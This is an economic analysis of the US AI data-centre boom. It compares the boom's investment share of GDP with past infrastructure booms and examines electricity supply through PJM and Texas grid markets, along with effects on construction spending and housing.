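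Official annual GDP figures begin in 1929, so nineteenth-century GDP is an estimate. If GDP in 1870 was a fifth larger than Tunguz assumes, the peak falls from 6.0 to 5.0 per cent, which still puts railways ahead of AI. Both averages start after the Civil War, so they miss the boom of the 1850s. Alfred Chandler, a historian of American business, put total investment in US railway securities at about $1.1 billion by 1859, most of it raised in the previous ten years. GDP in that decade averaged roughly $3.5 billion a year, so railways took about 2 per cent, close to the later average. Securities are only a rough guide to construction, since some of the money paid for land or covered losses.

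Analysts disagree on the size of even the telecoms boom, which is recent and well documented. Van Nieuwerburgh's average rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of GDP between drafts. Wachter and Wachter put the peak at about 1.5 per cent, while Tunguz and Slok put it at 1.2. Estimates depend on whether the analyst counts only phone and cable companies or also the internet firms that bought equipment.

US spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is 1.1 to 1.8 per cent of GDP, which is around or above the telecoms peak but below the highways' peak of 2.0 per cent. Apricitas ranks AI spending well above the peaks of the broadband, electricity and highway buildouts, but that is probably true only if all business software counts as AI. If Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 is right, AI will pass the highways' peak next year. Goldman Sachs considers 2.5 to 2.8 per cent unremarkable because investment in earlier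 general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP.

### How long the assets last

Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of an AI campus's cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 per cent of its value each year. At that rate, operators would largely replace today's hardware within four years. Railways lasted far longer. US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and kept growing until 1916.

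The same share of GDP therefore leaves less behind. If companies spent the $10.3 trillion evenly over the eight years, and equipment lost 25 per cent of its value a year while buildings and power systems lost 4 per cent, the assets would be worth about $6 trillion at the end of 2032. Wear and obsolescence would account for the other $4.3 trillion.

The short life of computing equipment also affects spending after the boom. Once the government had built the interstate highways, spending could fall, because repairs cost much less than construction. The computing equipment for 183 GW would cost about $5.1 trillion at today's prices. Replacing a quarter of it each year would cost $1.3 trillion, or about 3 per cent of GDP in 2032. If the equipment lasted six years, replacement would still cost about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Maintaining the capacity of a successful AI buildout would therefore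 require spending close to boom levels, unless cheaper chips could do the same work.

### Who paid, and what the crashes left

The federal government paid about 90 per cent of the cost of the interstate highways, mostly from fuel taxes, so the programme did not depend on investors' expectations of profit. Private investors paid for most of the railways, helped by government land grants, and for almost all of the telecoms boom. AI is also mainly a private investment, helped by state tax exemptions, so railways and telecoms are better guides than highways to how the AI boom might end.

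The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that technology booms, from the canals of the 1830s to the dot-com companies of the 1990s, have often led to overinvestment and then a market correction. Borrowing tends to make the correction worse. US railway companies laid 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, and in the 1870s a financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell their railway bonds. The telecoms industry had about $1 trillion of debt when it crashed, and 23 of its companies went bankrupt.

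The hyperscalers borrow less relative to their size, but Van Nieuwerburgh cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion needed for 2025–2028. Debt would cover about 40 per cent of the total. It often covers 70 to 80 per cent of a building's cost, because it mostly finances buildings and power systems while the hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment.

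Both crashes left useful assets behind. In 2002 telecoms companies were using only 2.7 per cent of their fibre-optic lines, but unused fibre does not wear out, and internet traffic eventually used much of it. The US had more railway track in 1890 than at the time of the 1873 crash. By 2020 about 63 per cent of the peak mileage had gone. Wachter and Wachter attribute the decline to the cars and highways that came decades later. They reject the view that it shows the boom was wasteful, and point out that GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. For the same reason, they consider it beside the point that some of today's chips will end up unused. They judge the investment by whether the gain in productivity justifies it when companies make it.

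Idle chips would still be less useful to later businesses than idle fibre. A GPU that loses 25 per cent of its value each year would lose about two thirds of it over four years of sitting unused, so cheap leftover hardware would help new businesses only if demand recovered quickly. The buildings, substations and power lines, which account for $3.3 trillion of the $10.3 trillion in spending, would last, though Van Nieuwerburgh warns that denser racks could make today's buildings expensive to adapt.

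### Slok's argument about speed

Torsten Slok of Apollo argues that the danger to the economy depends on how quickly investment has risen, because it can fall just as quickly. Bao sets out the comparison in a Chinese news report, *Apollo's Chief Economist: AI Is Burning Money at the Fastest Pace in History*.

| | Telecoms | Housing | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) | 3.1% (2027, forecast) |
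| Rise in share | 0.4 points (late 1990s) | 2.2 points (mid-1990s to 2005) | 2.5 points (2023 to 2027) |
| Rise per year | 0.15 points | 0.5 points (2002 to 2005) | 0.85 points (2025 to 2027) |

AI investment is less than half the size of the housing boom at its peak, but its share of GDP is rising almost twice as fast as housing's did at its fastest. The US had its mildest recession since the Second World War when telecoms investment fell, but the fall in housing investment, about 3.2 percentage points of GDP between early 2006 and late 2008, helped cause a financial crisis and a deep recession. Slok warns that AI investment could shrink about as fast as it grew if demand disappoints.

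Two earlier cases are too few to show whether speed, size or something else caused the damage. Housing also fits the rule poorly. Housing investment fell by more than a percentage point of GDP a year, at least twice as fast as it had risen, so the pace of a rise is a weak guide to the pace of the fall. Chip orders can stop sooner than house building, so AI investment might fall faster than it grew.

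A fall in AI capital spending would still hurt the US economy less than an equal fall in housing investment did, because housing relies mostly on American workers and materials. Slok's 3.1 per cent appears to cover the hyperscalers' worldwide capex. If 70 per cent of that spending is in the US and imports supply three quarters of the US portion, a complete reversal of the 2.5-point rise would directly reduce US GDP by about 0.4 per cent. Over three years, this would lower growth by about 0.15 points a year, roughly a seventh of the reduction caused by the housing slump.

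The larger risk to American spending comes through share prices. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, calculates that a $10 trillion fall in stock market wealth would reduce consumption by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Households cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose as for each dollar of stock wealth, and housing accounted for about half of the wealth lost in the 2008 crisis. With the direct loss of 0.4 per cent, the total is roughly 1 per cent of GDP, about a third of the fall in housing investment alone. In Furman's simulation of such a reversal, the economy also slows, and the losses come faster than the gains did.

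These estimates leave out losses to lenders, which made the housing slump so destructive. Bivens has not seen AI financing as fragile as that of the housing bubble. However, according to Xu, about $1.4 trillion of debt for AI projects has gone into off-balance-sheet and similar structures, and banks hold around half of it. In a project that is 90 per cent debt-financed, as Hyperion is, a 10 per cent fall in cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake, and a larger fall would cause losses for the lenders too. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call this a systemic risk, one that could threaten the whole financial system, but argues that current disclosure rules make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

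## Northern Virginia and Texas: supplying the electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of its November outlook. Earlier in the year, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

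The United States probably accounts for about half of the electricity that data centres use worldwide. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. Its central projection is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent, in 2030. If use grows at a steady rate from 2024 to 2028, the figure for 2025 is about 240 TWh, half of the IEA's world total.

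The Energy Institute, an industry body, puts US data centres' electricity use in 2025 much higher, at 313 TWh, or nearly 40 per cent of the world total, McCarthy reports in Canary Media. That implies a world total of about 800 TWh, so the Energy Institute must count more facilities than the IEA or assume that they run closer to full capacity.

Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers in use by the power each draws, then add cooling and other overheads. Their range for 2030 is 521–843 TWh. The estimate depends most on how hard servers work when they answer users' requests. Raising both their utilisation and their idle power from 20 to 30 per cent adds 133 TWh. Cutting the life of AI chips from five years to four subtracts 59 TWh, because fewer chips are running at any time.

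The central projection may be somewhat high. It assumes that all the custom AI chips in the shipment data, such as Google's, go to the US, although Google also runs some in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. The IEA's 2025 projection for the US in 2030 was lower, at about 430 TWh.

### What 183 GW would use

Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario adds 183 GW of US data centres by 2032. Running at full power all year, they would use 1,600 TWh, almost 40 per cent of the roughly 4,100 TWh that the whole country used in 2024. Data centres draw much less than full power on average, partly because operators reserve spare capacity in case equipment fails. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use is around 50 per cent of the capacity of the grid connection, which lowers the total to 800 TWh. Under Epoch AI's assumptions it would be about 1,000 TWh. The new data centres would therefore use the equivalent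 of 20–25 per cent of US electricity consumption in 2024.

At 50 per cent, Smith and colleagues' central projection requires 148 GW of grid connections by 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario requires about 23 GW a year. Smith and colleagues base their projection on expected equipment sales and do not model grid limits, so neither figure is evidence that the grid can supply the power.

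### Getting a grid connection in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia, the area west and south of Washington, DC, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, supplies electricity to most of them. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power market for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia.

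A new data centre typically goes through these steps:

1. The developer tells the utility where it wants power, how much and by when.
2. The utility's engineers model the local grid with the new load, including what would happen if a major line failed at a time of high demand. This shows which substations and lines the utility must build or strengthen.
3. The developer signs contracts in stages. It first agrees to pay for engineering work, then for construction, and finally signs a long-term agreement to buy electricity.
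4. The utility reports the expected load to PJM, which includes it in its regional forecast. PJM then checks whether the wider grid needs new lines and buys enough power plant capacity to meet the forecast.
5. The utility connects the site, and the data centre's demand rises over several years as the operator installs servers.

A developer can drop out at fairly low cost before signing the last contract, and it can ask several utilities for power for the same project. Regional forecasts can therefore include data centres that nobody will build.

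On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and wholesale markets, ordered PJM to justify its current rules for these steps or change them. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), the commission's concerns include how large users apply for service, how grid companies study the requests and whether other customers pay for the upgrades. Consumer advocates from five states replied that the order does not settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

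### How PJM buys future capacity

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and, separately, for capacity, which means being available when demand is highest. It sets the price of capacity in an auction for each year starting in June. PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve large enough to keep expected shortages to about one day in ten years, currently 20 per cent of that peak. Plant owners then offer capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all successful bidders the same price.

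PJM credits each plant only with the capacity that PJM can count on in difficult conditions. For example, a 500 MW gas plant credited with 400 MW would earn about $47 million a year at the latest price of $325 per MW per day.

The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve figure covers the whole region, including utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction.

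| Year from June | Price per MW per day | Total, $ billion | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Estimated price without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50.00 | 3.9 | 19.9% | 14.9% | – |
| 2023 | $34.13 | 2.2 | 20.3% | 14.9% | – |
| 2024 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% | – |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $388.57 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% | $529.80 |
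| 2028 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% | $554.72 |

The capacity price has risen elevenfold since the auction for 2024. It would have risen further without a cap, which PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The last two auctions reached the cap and still left PJM short. For 2028, PJM is 6.8 GW below its requirement, or about 4 per cent. It stresses that this means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

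High prices have attracted very little new supply so far. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added 525 MW in the latest auction, down from 774 MW in the one before. The 525 MW is about half of what Meta's El Paso campus alone will need for its computers. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, attributes the lack of new supply to uncertainty about future data centre demand and PJM's own rules, which makes new plants a risky investment. PJM says the price cap can also discourage investment.

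### How much of the increase data centres caused

Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. He attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion total, or 38 per cent, to existing and expected data centres, Utility Dive reports. For the last four auctions together, he estimates their share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent.

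Without data centres, the latest auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, still more than four times the total for 2024. Data centres account for about 44 per cent of the increase since then. Other causes include the retirement of coal plants and a new way of crediting plants, which from 2025 reduced the capacity that PJM counts.

The cap also hides part of data centres' effect on the cost. PJM estimates that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, assuming that plant owners had made the same offers. Without data centres, it would have cost $10.1 billion with or without the cap, because that total implies a price well below it. Data centres would therefore have added almost $20 billion to the uncapped cost, about two thirds of the total.

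PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2027 was about 5,250 MW higher than for 2026, and PJM (2025) attributed almost 5,100 MW of the increase to data centres.

### From the auction to household bills

Electricity retailers pay for capacity roughly in proportion to their customers' peak demand, and pass on the cost. The effect on bills was largest in June 2025, when the first high price took effect. FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, told FERC that its customers' bills would rise by 11 to 20 per cent, according to Utility Dive. The campaign group Consumers for a Better Grid puts the increase at $16–20 a month.

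The group's figure of $16–20 a month is plausible. The price rise from 2024 to 2025 adds about $7.30 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand, so a home that draws 2.2–2.7 kW at peak times would pay $16–20 more. At the latest price, a home that draws 2.5 kW would pay about $25 a month for capacity. By Bowring's estimate, data centres account for $9–10 of that.

Businesses pay more because they use more electricity. Peter Cavan, head of strategy at Unison Energy, expects the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reports. Bills should change little in June 2028, though, because the latest capacity price is close to the previous one.

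The auction's $16.4 billion overstates the cost to customers, according to Power Magazine, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts. Dominion, for example, owns power plants that earn the same high price its customers pay, which offsets much of the increase. Households in Maryland and New Jersey, where utilities generally don't own power plants, have less protection, so data centres in Virginia can raise capacity costs more for them than for Virginians.

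Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. PJM's wholesale costs so far in 2026 were $56.7 billion, 46 per cent higher than a year earlier, and data centre load made up 9 per cent of them, or about $5 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Data centres therefore account for less than a third of the nearly $18 billion increase in wholesale costs, though they account for much of the increase in capacity prices.

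### PJM's attempts to make data centres pay

In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the costs of their data centres. Bowring argues that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because one auction sets one price for everyone. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, and PJM to hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that cannot do so. Under his plan, households would not pay for capacity meant for data centres that never opened.

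One of the two other approaches PJM tried in 2026 was a one-time purchase of extra capacity to fill the 6.8 GW shortfall. FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large new loads, and by November analysts at Jefferies thought that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The lower forecasts could therefore shrink the planned purchase by more than 90 per cent without any new power plants.

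PJM's other plan would have let it cut power to new data centres of 50 MW or more during shortages from June 2027, unless they brought their own capacity. It would also have excluded data centres subject to these cuts from the auction forecast, as Chilsen (2026) explained in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*. FERC rejected the plan in October, according to Gayed (2026) in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter.

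The next regular auction, for 2029, was due in December 2026. In August the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents household customers, said in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that PJM was introducing stricter checks on large-load forecasts but would normally not finish its new forecast until February. The office added that local approval for data centres was becoming harder to get. In November PJM's market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that a December auction could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

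### Texas: a long queue and a separate grid

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and FERC's June orders do not apply to it. Texas has no capacity auction. Plant owners earn money mainly by selling electricity, at prices that can rise sharply during shortages. Therefore, unlike in PJM, an inflated forecast does not immediately raise bills, but it can still lead utilities to build unneeded power lines, which customers pay for.

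By the end of 2025, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 200 GW, most of it for data centres. The highest demand the Texas grid had met by then was about 85.5 GW, in August 2023. The IEA's November outlook lists Texas and Northern Virginia among the places where planned data centres far exceed what the grid can support.

Texas lawmakers responded in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers new users of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. These requirements are meant to remove speculative and duplicate requests. Large users that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that lets their utility cut their power in an emergency.

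In June 2026 Texas's utility regulator approved a transitional process in which ERCOT studies eligible grid connection requests of 75 MW or more together, Linklaters reports. When engineers study projects one at a time, each result depends on the projects ahead in the queue, so a cancellation can force them to redo later studies. Studying projects as a group should reduce the resulting delays.

Only a small part of the queue is likely to become real demand this decade. S&P Global expects Texas data centres to draw 13.5 GW from the grid in 2026, up 35.9 per cent (about 3.6 GW) from a year earlier. If that growth rate continued, they would draw about 46 GW in 2030, less than a quarter of the 200 GW requested. Even 46 GW may be too high, because growth rates usually fall as the total gets larger.

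National evidence is consistent with this, including the one-third abandonment rate that Brandsaas and colleagues found. Data centres that do open generally draw less electricity than they requested.

### Turbines, transformers and power lines

A data centre can be built in two years or less, but much of the equipment that powers it takes longer. In 2025 a buyer without a reserved place in the manufacturer's queue could expect to wait about five years for a large gas turbine. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, took roughly two to four years. A new high-voltage line usually takes four to eight years in advanced economies, largely because of permits and disputes over the route.

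These delays help explain why PJM's high prices have brought so little new supply. PJM used to hold each auction more than three years before the capacity was due, but it held the most recent one only about 23 months ahead. A company that won a contract in that auction could not build a plant in time unless it had already ordered a turbine. PJM blames its shortfall in the auction for 2027 on both data centre demand and "global supply chain friction".

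Delays in upgrading power lines have made the problem worse in and around Northern Virginia. PJM reports that the delays significantly affected its limits on how much power Dominion's area and parts of the mid-Atlantic can import. All areas paid the same price in the latest auction because the whole PJM region was short of supply, so the delays did not raise the price in Virginia alone.

### Generating power on site

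Many developers plan to generate their own power. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned US data centres would have power plants on their own side of the electricity meter, most of them burning gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, began by generating its own power.

A data centre needs about $28 billion of computing equipment per GW of capacity, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Wachter and Wachter assume that this equipment loses 25 per cent of its value a year, so a year spent idle for lack of power would waste $7 billion. An on-site power plant can therefore cost much more than grid power and still pay for itself if it lets the site open a year earlier.

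On-site power does not fully solve the shortage, though. Large on-site plants need the same scarce gas turbines as utilities, and a site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case one fails. Some developers therefore use smaller engines, fuel cells or batteries. A temporary on-site plant only postpones the demand on the grid, as the consulting firm Charles River Associates (2026) points out in a forecast for PJM.

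A data centre can also connect directly to an existing power plant. If it draws 500 MW from a neighbouring plant that produces 500 MW, the meter shows no net use of the grid. The data centre may therefore pay little towards the grid, yet it relies on the grid whenever the plant breaks down. FERC found that PJM's rules for this arrangement were no longer fair when applied to large users, because they shifted costs to other customers. It told PJM to change the rules and offer new types of service, including one that PJM can interrupt. In April 2026 FERC accepted only part of PJM's response, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

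Connecting a data center to an existing plant also takes power away from other customers unless someone adds supply. A recent agreement between Google and the nuclear operator Constellation helps more because it adds 890 MW of new nuclear supply, Gayed reports. That is more than all the new capacity in PJM's last auction.

### Using less power at peak times

PJM has to buy enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data centre that cuts its use in those hours needs less new capacity, even if it runs at full power the rest of the time. Factories and other customers already sell this kind of flexibility. PJM bought about 7,000 MW of it in its latest auction, which was 5 per cent of the total and almost 300 MW less than in the previous auction.

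AI data centres, too, can temporarily cut their power use, at least on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 per cent for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The trial does not prove that a 1 GW campus could do the same, especially if it mostly serves users who expect immediate answers. It should be easier at campuses that train models, because training jobs can usually wait.

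The cost of idling a data centre for a few dozen hours a year looks manageable. If computing equipment at a 1 GW site loses $7 billion of value a year, each idle hour costs about $0.8 million. Fifty idle hours would cost $40 million, a third of the $119 million that 1 GW of capacity costs at PJM's latest price. This leaves out penalties for broken service contracts and revenue lost if customers go elsewhere, which could be larger. A data centre that does not pay the full cost of the capacity it needs has little reason to cut its use, because it would bear the cost of idling without receiving the full saving.

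Grid operators can also force cuts in an emergency. During a heat wave in May 2026, the US Department of Energy allowed PJM to curtail data centres and other large users, according to Energy Central.

### Whether power will limit the spending

High electricity prices alone are unlikely to stop the AI buildout. A data centre with 1 GW of total power capacity would use about 5.5 TWh a year under Epoch AI's assumptions. At an illustrative $100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $550 million, while the computing equipment would lose $7 billion in value. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by only about 7 per cent. Most households and factories are far more sensitive to electricity prices, so data centres can outbid them if power is scarce.

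Developers can also go where power is available. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, finds that new capacity is emerging in states outside the main data centre markets as developers look for power and land. According to S&P Global, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and Indiana together will add at least 8 GW of data centre demand on the grid in 2026, a large increase given the industry's complaints of shortages that year.

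The argument for a limit is that money cannot always speed up equipment deliveries and permits. The IEA finds that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth scenarios less likely, despite booming investment. The grid must also serve other growing users. The forecasts that Smith and colleagues use imply that total US electricity demand will rise by about a third from 2024 to 2030, with data centres accounting for only a third of that increase. Local opposition has already helped to stop some large data centre projects, and the rating agency Morningstar DBRS has warned that new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could make projects less certain.

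Up to 2028, power shortages are more likely to delay spending or move it elsewhere than to limit the total. Companies have already ordered much of the equipment for those years, and on-site generation can cover some of the shortfall. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion because of delays, but did not say how many of its late suppliers were waiting for power.

The limit is more serious for the 183 GW scenario. It needs 23 GW a year until 2032, a third more than Smith and colleagues project, and their projection doesn't model grid limits. Work on plants and lines for 2031 and 2032 would have to be under way soon, but PJM's last auction brought in about half a gigawatt of new supply. The IEA sees a possible longer-term upside if investment relieves shortages of energy equipment and chips. Utilities could then supply much of the planned capacity, but probably several years after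 2032.

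## US construction: data centres, housing and skilled workers

Spending on US data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 94 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Peck's (2026) *Data center boom stays red-hot*. The figure comes from the Census Bureau, whose monthly series had risen 11 times in a row and had never before passed $100 billion. Data centres are still a small part of construction. They made up about 6 per cent of private construction in September, up from about 3 per cent a year earlier. In October they made up 4.7 per cent of all construction, which includes public works such as roads and schools, based on the total in FRED's *Total Construction Spending* (2026).

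### Spending since 2022

The table gives the annual rate for each May and for the latest month. The amounts for May 2022, 2023 and 2026 are calculated from published growth rates.

| | Annual rate | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | about $12 billion | – |
| May 2023 | about $16 billion | about 33% |
| May 2024 | $27 billion | 69% |
| May 2025 | $37.4 billion | 39% |
| May 2026 | about $66 billion | about 76% |
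| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | 94% |

Spending on data centre construction has grown unevenly. It rose by only 4.4 per cent between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Voronoi's *U.S. Data Center Construction Spending Surges with AI Demand* (2025), but grew at an annualised rate of 217 per cent from May to September 2026, according to Obando's *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (2026). The Census Bureau warns that a trend in a single category can take up to eight months to establish, and the 11 straight increases in data centre spending exceed that period.

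The Census Bureau revises these figures, sometimes heavily. Its first estimate for April 2026 was $50.7 billion, according to Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026). A rise from there to $66 billion in May would be 30 per cent in one month, so the bureau has probably raised its earlier figures. If it raised the 2025 figures too, the table overstates growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

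Higher building costs account for part of the increase. Even in constant 2021 dollars, though, monthly US spending on data centre construction nearly tripled between late 2022 and January 2026, according to Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026).

### Why construction costs less than equipment

The U.S. Census Bureau measures the value of the work builders complete each month. Under its *Definitions of Construction*, this value includes electrical work, central air conditioning, backup power, utility connections, architects' fees and interest paid during construction. It excludes land, racks and servers.

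Construction is roughly 20 per cent of the full cost of a data centre, according to Axios (2026). The Bank of Italy's cost per rack implies 26 per cent, and Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus 32 per cent, including the power supply. At those shares, $105 billion a year of construction implies total data-centre spending of $330–525 billion a year. That is close to the $350–575 billion equivalent to 1.1–1.8 per cent of GDP, although the Census figure also covers data centres unrelated to AI.

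The match is also rough because servers arrive after the building is up. Much of the equipment that companies bought this autumn went into buildings put up a year or more ago, when construction spending was about half its present level. If companies fill the buildings now under construction, equipment spending should keep rising in 2027.

Construction makes up a larger share of a data centre's contribution to US GDP than of its cost, because builders import little. If a data centre costs $100, including $26 for construction, Furman's import assumptions imply that the construction adds about $23 to US GDP and the $74 of equipment adds only $7 or $8.

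### What else is being built

Most other kinds of private construction are shrinking. The table uses the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026).

| Private construction, September 2026 | Annual rate, $ billion | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New single-family homes | 403 | −2.4% |
| New apartment buildings | 116 | −0.2% |
| Home improvements | 329 | −18.0% |
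| Power | 172 | +12.1% |
| Factories | 167 | −17.9% |
| Offices, including data centres | 146 | +39.5% |
| Shops, warehouses and other commercial buildings | 116 | −4.4% |
| Health care | 58 | −1.7% |

In August Knightley found that only data centre and power construction were growing. The September figures are largely consistent with this, although construction of religious, communication and leisure buildings also grew, adding only about $2.4 billion in total. Construction of ordinary offices fell. Data centres, which are counted as offices, now make up more than two thirds of private office construction, up from 11 per cent before the pandemic.

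Offices (including data centres) and power together gained $60 billion over the year. All other private construction apart from housing lost $42 billion, of which factories accounted for $36 billion. Besides the end of the chip-plant subsidies, the causes include dwindling public money from the Inflation Reduction Act and uncertainty over tariffs, which has made companies more reluctant to commit to new plants, according to the American Institute of Architects' *July 2026 Consensus Construction Forecast* (2026).

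AIA's forecasters expect commercial construction to grow by 4.8 per cent in 2026, but would expect a fall of 1 per cent without data centres (*Uneven Growth Persists Across Nonresidential Construction as Economic Uncertainty Lingers*, 2026).

### Whether data centres crowd out homes

Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 while spending on AI equipment surged (Lichtenberg 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). Data centres could be holding back home building by taking workers and materials that house builders need, or by pushing up interest rates.

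Home buyers are scarce, which suggests that a shortage of workers is not builders' main problem. If it were, buyers would be waiting for homes that builders could not finish. Lichtenberg reports that the home builders' association's index of buyer traffic stood at 18 in early October, its lowest reading in nearly 15 years. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects builders to start 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019.

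The timing does not fit a labour shortage either. Data centre construction grew by almost half between May and September 2026. Over the same four months, spending on new single-family homes fell only 1.3 per cent, and spending on new apartment buildings was flat. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026) reports that builders started homes at an annual rate of 1.309 million in October, 2.8 per cent more than a year earlier. The margin of error is too large to tell whether starts rose, but they show no sign of a collapse. Permits, which come before starts, were down 8.7 per cent, so home building could weaken further.

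Home improvements accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the fall in private residential spending over the year to September. The estimate of improvement spending is erratic, however, and dropped 13 per cent in September alone. Over the first nine months of 2026, spending on new single-family homes fell by 4.8 per cent and on improvements by 5.5 per cent. Once's *Construction spending slides 1.9% as mortgage rates weigh on homes* (2026), in the trade magazine Mortgage Professional, attributes the weakness in both to high mortgage rates.

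The average rate on a 30-year mortgage was 7.32 per cent in late October. Kelly points out that this is slightly below the 50-year average of 7.68 per cent, so the rate alone cannot explain the slump. The larger problem is that buyers must borrow at this rate to pay prices that surged after the pandemic.

Data centres have contributed to high interest rates. Furman estimates that the AI boom, including the rise in share prices, has raised the Federal Reserve's main interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points. If mortgage rates rose by the same amount, the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan would be about $95 higher, or 3.6 per cent. That would put off some buyers, but it is a modest part of why homes are unaffordable. Long-term rates also usually move less than the Fed's rate, although some analysts attribute a much larger rise in Treasury yields to AI.

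Falling factory construction has probably eased the competition for workers. Spending on it fell by $36 billion in a year, equal to about 70 per cent of the increase in data centre construction, and chip plants need many of the same electricians and pipefitters as data centres. But workers are not always where they are needed, and some projects still lose out. Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026) quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, who described other projects as "being held back" despite the demand for data centres and power.

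The evidence suggests that data centres account for a small part of the weakness in home building, mainly through their effect on interest rates. Competition for workers and materials is more likely to raise the cost of a home than to stop builders from starting it.

### Electricians and other trades

Building data centres takes a different mix of workers from building houses. In the Bank of Italy's breakdown, electrical systems make up 46 per cent of the cost of the building and its systems, cooling 33 per cent and the structure 21 per cent. Data centre projects therefore rely heavily on electricians, pipefitters and cooling specialists. House builders compete for some of these workers, but they also depend on carpenters, roofers and bricklayers, whom data centres need far less.

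Contractors report that workers are scarce. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) lists limited labour among the main risks to further growth, along with rising material and interest costs. Such reports need some caution, because an employer may report a shortage when it cannot find workers at the wage it wants to pay.

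Some trades can be short of workers while the rest of the industry lacks work. Contractors' backlog, the work they have signed up for but not yet done, fell in October. Anirban Basu, chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade association, attributed the fall to worsening prospects among the 88 per cent of contractors without data centre contracts, according to Obando's *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026). Contractors are also gloomy about high construction costs, according to Obando's *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (2026).

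The 12 per cent of contractors with data centre work earn much higher margins on it, so they can offer high pay for scarce skilled workers. A school or clinic that needs the same electricians has to match that pay or wait.

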